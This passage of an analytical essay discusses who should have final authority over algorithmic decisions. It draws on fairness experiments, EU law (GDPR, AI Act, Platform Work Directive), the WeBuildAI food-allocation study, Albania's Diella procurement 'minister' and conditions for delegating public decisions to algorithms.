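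Calling an algorithm "well-calibrated" can also hide a choice about fairness. Suppose 20 per cent of 1,000 new couriers and 10 per cent of 1,000 established couriers commit fraud. An algorithm catches 90 per cent of the fraudsters in each group, and 90 per cent of the accounts it closes in each group belong to fraudsters. It closes 200 new couriers' accounts, 20 of them wrongly, and 100 established couriers' accounts, 10 of them wrongly. It treats the groups alike by both measures, but it wrongly closes the accounts of 2.5 per cent of honest new couriers (20 of 800) and 1.1 per cent of honest established ones (10 of 900). Huq acknowledges this kind of conflict, treats it as a question of equity rather than accuracy, and points out that human decisions can distribute errors just as unevenly.

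His proposal does less for the individual courier. An algorithm can meet every standard and still close 30 honest accounts, including hers. Good calibration doesn't restore her income, and improving the algorithm will mainly help other people later. She also needs a way to correct a mistake in her own case. People can have both a right to a sound system and a right to contest its decisions, and the extra errors from appeals are a reason to design the appeals carefully.

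### What people find fair

Experiments give mixed results on whether people consider human decisions fairer, a view that might support a right to such decisions if it were common. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, according to NJB's seminar notice, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

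People saw the algorithm's decisions as less fair than the human judge's. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, closed the gap among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like purely human ones.

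Chen and colleagues warn that this could lead to "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. The manager with 72 seconds per case could therefore protect the platform by making its process look fair beforehand and taking the blame afterwards.

In an experiment described in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that the reviewer's profile affected how able and honest people thought the reviewer was, which in turn affected how fair they thought the decision was.

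Outside the courtroom, people may care less about who decides. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in 39 courses at a German university, where students ranked the presentation or project topics they wanted. The researchers randomly chose whether to tell each course that the lecturer or an AI would allocate the topics. In fact, the same simple matching algorithm allocated them every time. In the "human" courses, the lecturers paused for two or three minutes to appear to be deciding.

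The analysis covered 329 students. On a scale from 1 to 5, average perceived fairness was about 3.7 in the "AI" courses and 3.8 in the "human" ones. The data were about five times as likely if the label made no difference as if it did. Telling students that the process was fair had no detectable effect either. Students who considered their result more favourable rated the process much fairer, trusted it more and felt less outrage.

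That last finding doesn't prove that good results make a process seem fair, because students rated their own results and might have liked them more if they already trusted the process. In a separate online experiment, Pfeuffer (one of the same researchers) and others addressed this by giving 929 people favourable or unfavourable AI decisions. The outcome was again the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, though the experiment had no human decision-maker for comparison.

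People can also prefer one kind of decision-maker beforehand but react better to the decisions of another. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an experiment in which people preferred algorithms to human decision-makers but were less satisfied with the algorithms' decisions and rated them less fair.

Getting an unwanted seminar topic is much less serious than losing a job, so the German results may not apply to couriers. Also, all these studies measure only whether a process seems fair. If seeming fair were enough, the platform could satisfy its couriers with a manager who barely looked at their files.

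### What European law secures

Several protections in European law require a human decision, a review or an explanation. The oldest now in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Huq read this in 2020 as a right to opt out. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

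The prohibition has three exceptions: when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore secures a human decision by default, but under the exceptions it often secures only a human review. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of that review.

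The SCHUFA ruling also made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human signature. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated credit scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. In effect, the court considered who had authority in practice as well as formally. An Amsterdam appeal court had taken a similar approach earlier that year, when it found that Uber staff had played little more than a symbolic role in closing several drivers' accounts.

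In February 2025, the Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

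Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. High-risk uses include hiring and dismissing workers, assessing eligibility for public benefits, and credit scoring. Article 14 doesn't entitle anyone to a human decision, but Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output.

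Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, argues that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task for the judges who use them to do alone. If so, a platform manager with a few minutes per case is even less likely to succeed. Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it for these uses until as late as 2 December 2027. Workers therefore can't safely count on its protection before then.

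The Platform Work Directive comes closest to giving the courier what she wants. It requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for contracts or consent. The platform must also give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, compensate her.

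The EU adopted the directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The directive also offers some protection against moral crumple zones. The people who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the training and authority to override those systems, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. The platform must also employ enough overseers, but the directive sets no minimum time for each case, so national regulators and courts will have to decide whether 72 seconds is enough.

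## Public debate sets the rule, an algorithm applies it

The Platform Work Directive puts a person at the end of the process, when a courier is about to lose her account. The main compromise in the dispute over final authority puts people at the beginning instead. They debate in public how to weigh their goals, write down the result, and let an algorithm apply it to every case. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

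- Evidence can't settle how much each goal matters, so the people who will live with the results should decide that.
- Once they have decided, applying the rule is mostly a matter of collecting facts, predicting outcomes and being consistent.
- Algorithms often do this better than officials.
- Therefore people should have final authority over rule decisions, and algorithms over case decisions.

Each side gets much of what it wants but also gives something up. People who care about public judgement get to set the decision threshold, which no forecast can supply, and those who worry about inconsistent decisions get a system where a resident's care no longer depends on who assesses her. But an official can't show mercy on her own initiative, and an expert has to apply weights she thinks are foolish if the town voted for them.

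Most objections attack the claim that applying a rule is routine.

### Sharing out donated food

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known attempt at something like this compromise. The researchers spent a year helping people design a rule for distributing donated food at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens call the charity when they have food about to expire. A dispatcher at the charity chooses a food pantry, shelter or similar organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and 20 per cent of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations.

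Any rule would have to balance need against distance. Sending food to the nearest recipient keeps drives short, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food tends to stay there. Sending it to the poorest areas can mean longer drives and more work finding volunteers.

Twenty-three participants, drawn from the charity's staff, its volunteers, donors and recipient organisations, took part in designing the rule:

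1. The researchers picked eight factors that people had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the poverty rate where a recipient's clients live, and the weeks since its last donation.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one should get the food. From these choices, a program estimated how much weight the person gave each factor.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own points tables. They saw where the table and the estimated weights disagreed, then chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the estimated weights and five chose their own table.
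4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible recipients. The system combined the rankings with the Borda rule, under which a recipient in place k on a list of m gets m − k points.
5. A screen showed the dispatcher the 12 recipients with the most points, and the dispatcher picked one.

Participants also said how many votes each group should have. On average they gave 46 per cent to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each staff member's model counted about as much as those of eight donors.

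Lee and colleagues then tested the rule on 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipients that received least would have got about 20 per cent of the food instead of 5 per cent. The typical donation would have gone to an area with a poverty rate of 21.6 per cent instead of 18.3, and the charity would have been no less efficient.

This is a real improvement, but the dispatchers used for comparison had no agreed rule. On an inequality index from 0 (everyone gets the same) to 100 (one recipient gets everything), the dispatchers scored 68, the new rule 42 and a random draw 32. A random draw ignores need and distance, so it isn't a serious alternative, but its score shows that much of the gain in equality needn't have come from participation. The researchers didn't test a formula that the staff had written alone, so their results support using a consistent rule more than they support designing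 it together.

By taking part, staff discovered that they had been following different policies, with some favouring mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers mostly wanted short drives, but learned that some gave just as much weight to need. Participants generally came to trust the charity more. One volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, though she still thought the algorithm was fair.

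The method of asking also affected the answers. One staff member focused on practical matters such as travel time when she chose between pairs of recipients, but favoured poor areas when she wrote a points table. She kept the model based on her choices between pairs, but a study using only points tables would have recorded a different policy for her.

This was barely a public debate. Participants mostly built their models separately, and only five attended the one-hour workshop on combining them. All but one of the participants were white, and nobody who depended on the food took part, so staff from recipient organisations represented the people who did. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that organisations may ignore public input or use it to justify bad outcomes. A charity could use it to justify a bad outcome by choosing more selectively whom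 to invite.

Later projects have mostly taken up only part of the idea. Alexandros Psomas, who worked on WeBuildAI, later helped automate a similar service in Indiana. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes how that team chose its algorithm through proofs and experiments, without asking the people affected to vote. In Montreal, a 2025 project called LIVS worked with 30 community organisations and did use paired comparisons, on a much larger scale. It collected 37,710 comparisons of images of public spaces, but used them to train an image generator rather than to decide who gets what. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI and MID-Space, another participatory project, as evidence that communities can bring algorithms closer to local values, and accepts that doing this for a whole country is complex.

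### Turning law into code

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers make policy when they translate rules into software. People write laws in ordinary language, while a program needs exact instructions. If an assembly gives families with children priority for housing, a programmer has to decide whether a child who spends half the week with each parent counts for both households, one or neither. Her choice becomes the policy for every such family, although nobody voted on it.

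Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, including one that denied food stamps to people with drug convictions, contrary to state law. US agencies normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments before making a new rule, but the programmers had changed the rules without doing either.

Officials also fill gaps in the law, but less consistently than programs do. If an agency publishes a program's code, outsiders can see how it fills those gaps and dispute the result. Citron's remedies rely on this advantage. She wanted agencies to publish their code, test it, and avoid automating policies that call for discretion.

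An assembly could also check the translation without reading any code. The programmers could show members what the program would do with 50 borderline families, and members could approve or change the results. This would probably catch the shared custody problem, but not a problem that nobody had thought to include.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Every public service has cases like Meehl's professor with the broken leg. A flood might close half the pantries in a city, or a donor might offer to deliver the food herself, which would make the volunteers' travel time irrelevant. Participants in the Pittsburgh study anticipated such cases, and almost all of them wanted a dispatcher to make the final choice. One staff member pointed out that the computer would never have details such as which organisation loved peaches and made peach pies. So even there, the algorithm only proposed recipients.

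A partial solution is to send unusual cases to a person. Suppose a housing office gets 10,000 applications a year and its rule fits 200 of them badly. If the program flags 500 applications that differ from those in its tests, including 120 of the 200, officials will find 60 per cent of the problem cases by reading 5 per cent of the files. The other 80 applicants will need a way to appeal.

A general AI model could do more, because it can take account of a rule's purpose. If the town explains that short drives matter because volunteers are scarce, the model can infer that distance doesn't matter when the donor delivers. But the model is then interpreting the rule, and two sensible interpretations can favour different people, so the town would be letting it decide part of the rule as well as the individual cases. The town could limit this by publishing each new interpretation and letting the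 assembly reverse it for future cases, as a legislature can change a law after a court has interpreted it.

### Details that no assembly sees

Some design choices look too technical to debate but still affect who gets what. One is the use of the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose a shelter and a pantry are the only candidates for a donation, and 55 of 100 voters prefer the shelter, so it gets the food. Then an after-school club joins the list. The 55 voters rank it last, and the 45 who prefer the pantry rank it second, ahead of the shelter. The shelter now has 110 points, the pantry 145 and the club 45. Adding the club has moved the donation from the shelter to the pantry, even though no voter has changed their mind about those two.

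Participants in Pittsburgh found it hard to think of an alternative to the Borda rule, and one said he was fine with it for that reason. The researchers had at least explained and published their method, but a commercial supplier may do neither. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement of how many hours of home care people needed with an algorithm. The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) reports that a lawsuit revealed mistakes in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes, after people had already lost hours of care.

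Inspection is not always enough. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. Governments may also depend on private companies for the system's data and computing power, a problem the researchers think is often worst in the Global South.

Governments can refuse to buy a system they can't inspect. Their contracts can also require the supplier to keep the version they tested and reserve the right to run their own test cases. These conditions work well for a points table but less well for a general AI model, which is much harder to inspect. If an assembly can express its rule as a points table, the office has little reason to buy a more complicated system to apply it.

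### Officials who stop practising

Delegating cases may also leave officials unable to judge the system. Medicine provides some evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The researchers didn't assign examinations at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

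Officials who supervise a system may not all need the skill of deciding cases. An auditor can compare error rates without ever having assessed a family, but somebody still has to know what a good decision looks like to count the errors.

The housing office could preserve that knowledge by having officials decide one application in 20, or 500 a year, before they see the algorithm's result. Comparing the two sets of decisions would also provide an independent check. If most of the disagreements involved separated parents, the assembly would know which part of the rule to review.

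### Delegation under existing law

Even a well-designed rule needs legal authority. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that US agencies could delegate many decisions to machine-learning algorithms without any change in the main principles of public law. Three parts of their argument matter most here:

- Congress may delegate power only if it gives an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest". An algorithm needs a goal stated in mathematics, so it has less room to wander than an official does.
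- For a fair procedure, courts weigh what a person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much extra safeguards would help, and what those safeguards would cost the government. An accurate algorithm does well on the risk of mistakes.
- Agencies must give reasons, but they can do so by disclosing the algorithm's goal, its data and the results of tests. They needn't explain every step of the calculation.

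This fits the compromise closely, because public debate could help set the mathematical goal. But a precise goal doesn't show that the person who chose it had the power to do so, which was one reason the humanities grant cancellations failed in court. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the home care algorithm while residents sued over the lack of proper public notice, so Citron's complaint about rules that skip public comment already has some legal force. Existing law can block careless delegation without ruling out all delegation, at least when somebody has the money and time to sue.

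### Albania's AI minister

Albania appeared to go much further when its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced on 11 September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement. Diella would assess every bid independently and help make public tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that AKSHI, the national information society agency, developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella has no staff or budget of its own. DW reported that when the new parliament met on 18 September, screens in the chamber showed an avatar in traditional dress saying "I may not be human, but I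 am constitutional". About two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* judged that the system was not really part of the government.

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. According to ABC Color, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found in September 2026 that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. A video message released in November in Diella's voice listed 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, but no tenders, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026).

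Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. Albania's Constitutional Court rejected their case on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The court added that using a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds that power by law remains responsible. Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have decided the merits because a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility.

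ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the ruling did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional, because the court held that it couldn't review the decrees on the grounds the opposition had raised. The ruling did make clear that formal authority belongs to Rama and the procurement officials.

Effective authority will depend on a system the government is still building. On 17 November, Rama presented a new procurement model in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella will keep a file on each business so firms no longer have to gather paperwork for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as promising that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually.

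Manual checks would help, but corruption can occur before any scoring begins. Suppose an agency is buying ambulances, and an official writes a specification that only one manufacturer can meet. Even if nobody has tampered with the algorithm, it will award the contract to that manufacturer. Anyone able to alter the bidders' files could also determine the outcome.

Albanian anti-corruption prosecutors suspect that managers at AKSHI, the agency behind the AI minister Diella, took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing. The allegations are unproven, but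 if they are true, people who ran the agency behind an anti-corruption system were corrupt.

Rama named Diella minister about a year before officials finished drafting the specifications, so the public had no definite rule to debate. Diella therefore provides little evidence about how well an algorithm can apply a publicly debated rule.

### Conditions for safe delegation

According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the Albanian court also said that before using AI, public bodies should have a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against bias, and the power to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. Engin and colleagues argue that a person must remain answerable for decisions that exercise governing authority, however good the algorithm is. They call this a "non-delegable core". These requirements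 are sensible, but an office could meet all of them on paper and still run a bad system.

Published rules make the other safeguards possible, since people can't easily appeal against a criterion they can't see. But publication can also help people cheat. If a tax office revealed exactly which deductions trigger an audit, people would claim fewer of those deductions and more of others. The office could instead publish its goals, weights and error rates, and show the exact triggers only to an independent auditor.

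A trial before use can reveal common faults, and it needn't put anyone at risk if officials keep deciding the cases while the algorithm runs alongside them. Australia's consultants recommended this for the home care tool. Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a trial of 500 cases has about a 61 per cent chance of including no affected cases. The office would need about 3,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and someone would still have to recognise the fault. Appeals can pick up some faults that a trial misses, but only where people complain.

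Expiry dates get less attention but may be more useful than they seem. An algorithm normally stays in use until somebody stops it, but if its authorisation lapses after two years, somebody has to make the case for keeping it. A two-year limit would have forced Australian ministers to defend Robodebt's income averaging in 2017, though they might have renewed it anyway. Frequent renewals need frequent debates, however, and *The Right to AI* warns that people tire of consultations that produce no tangible results. A longer term, with an earlier review if errors exceed a published limit, would require less of the public.

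Irreversible decisions justify stricter human control. Suppose a city uses an algorithm to identify old buildings that are too dangerous to keep, and it wrongly flags 40 of 1,000 sound ones. The city could require a surveyor to agree before it demolishes a building. If she assesses the 40 independently and wrongly agrees on one in five, the city will lose 8 sound buildings. If she sees the algorithm's result first and wrongly agrees on four in five, it will lose 32. She should therefore record her own judgment before she sees the algorithm's result.

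The extra check also leaves more of the dangerous buildings standing. If the algorithm and the surveyor each independently recognise 90 per cent of them, both will recognise only 81 per cent. The city can usually accept this, because it can fence off a disputed building while it investigates. Requiring two approvals makes less sense when waiting can also cause irreversible loss, as when an archive is deciding whether to record the last speakers of a dialect.
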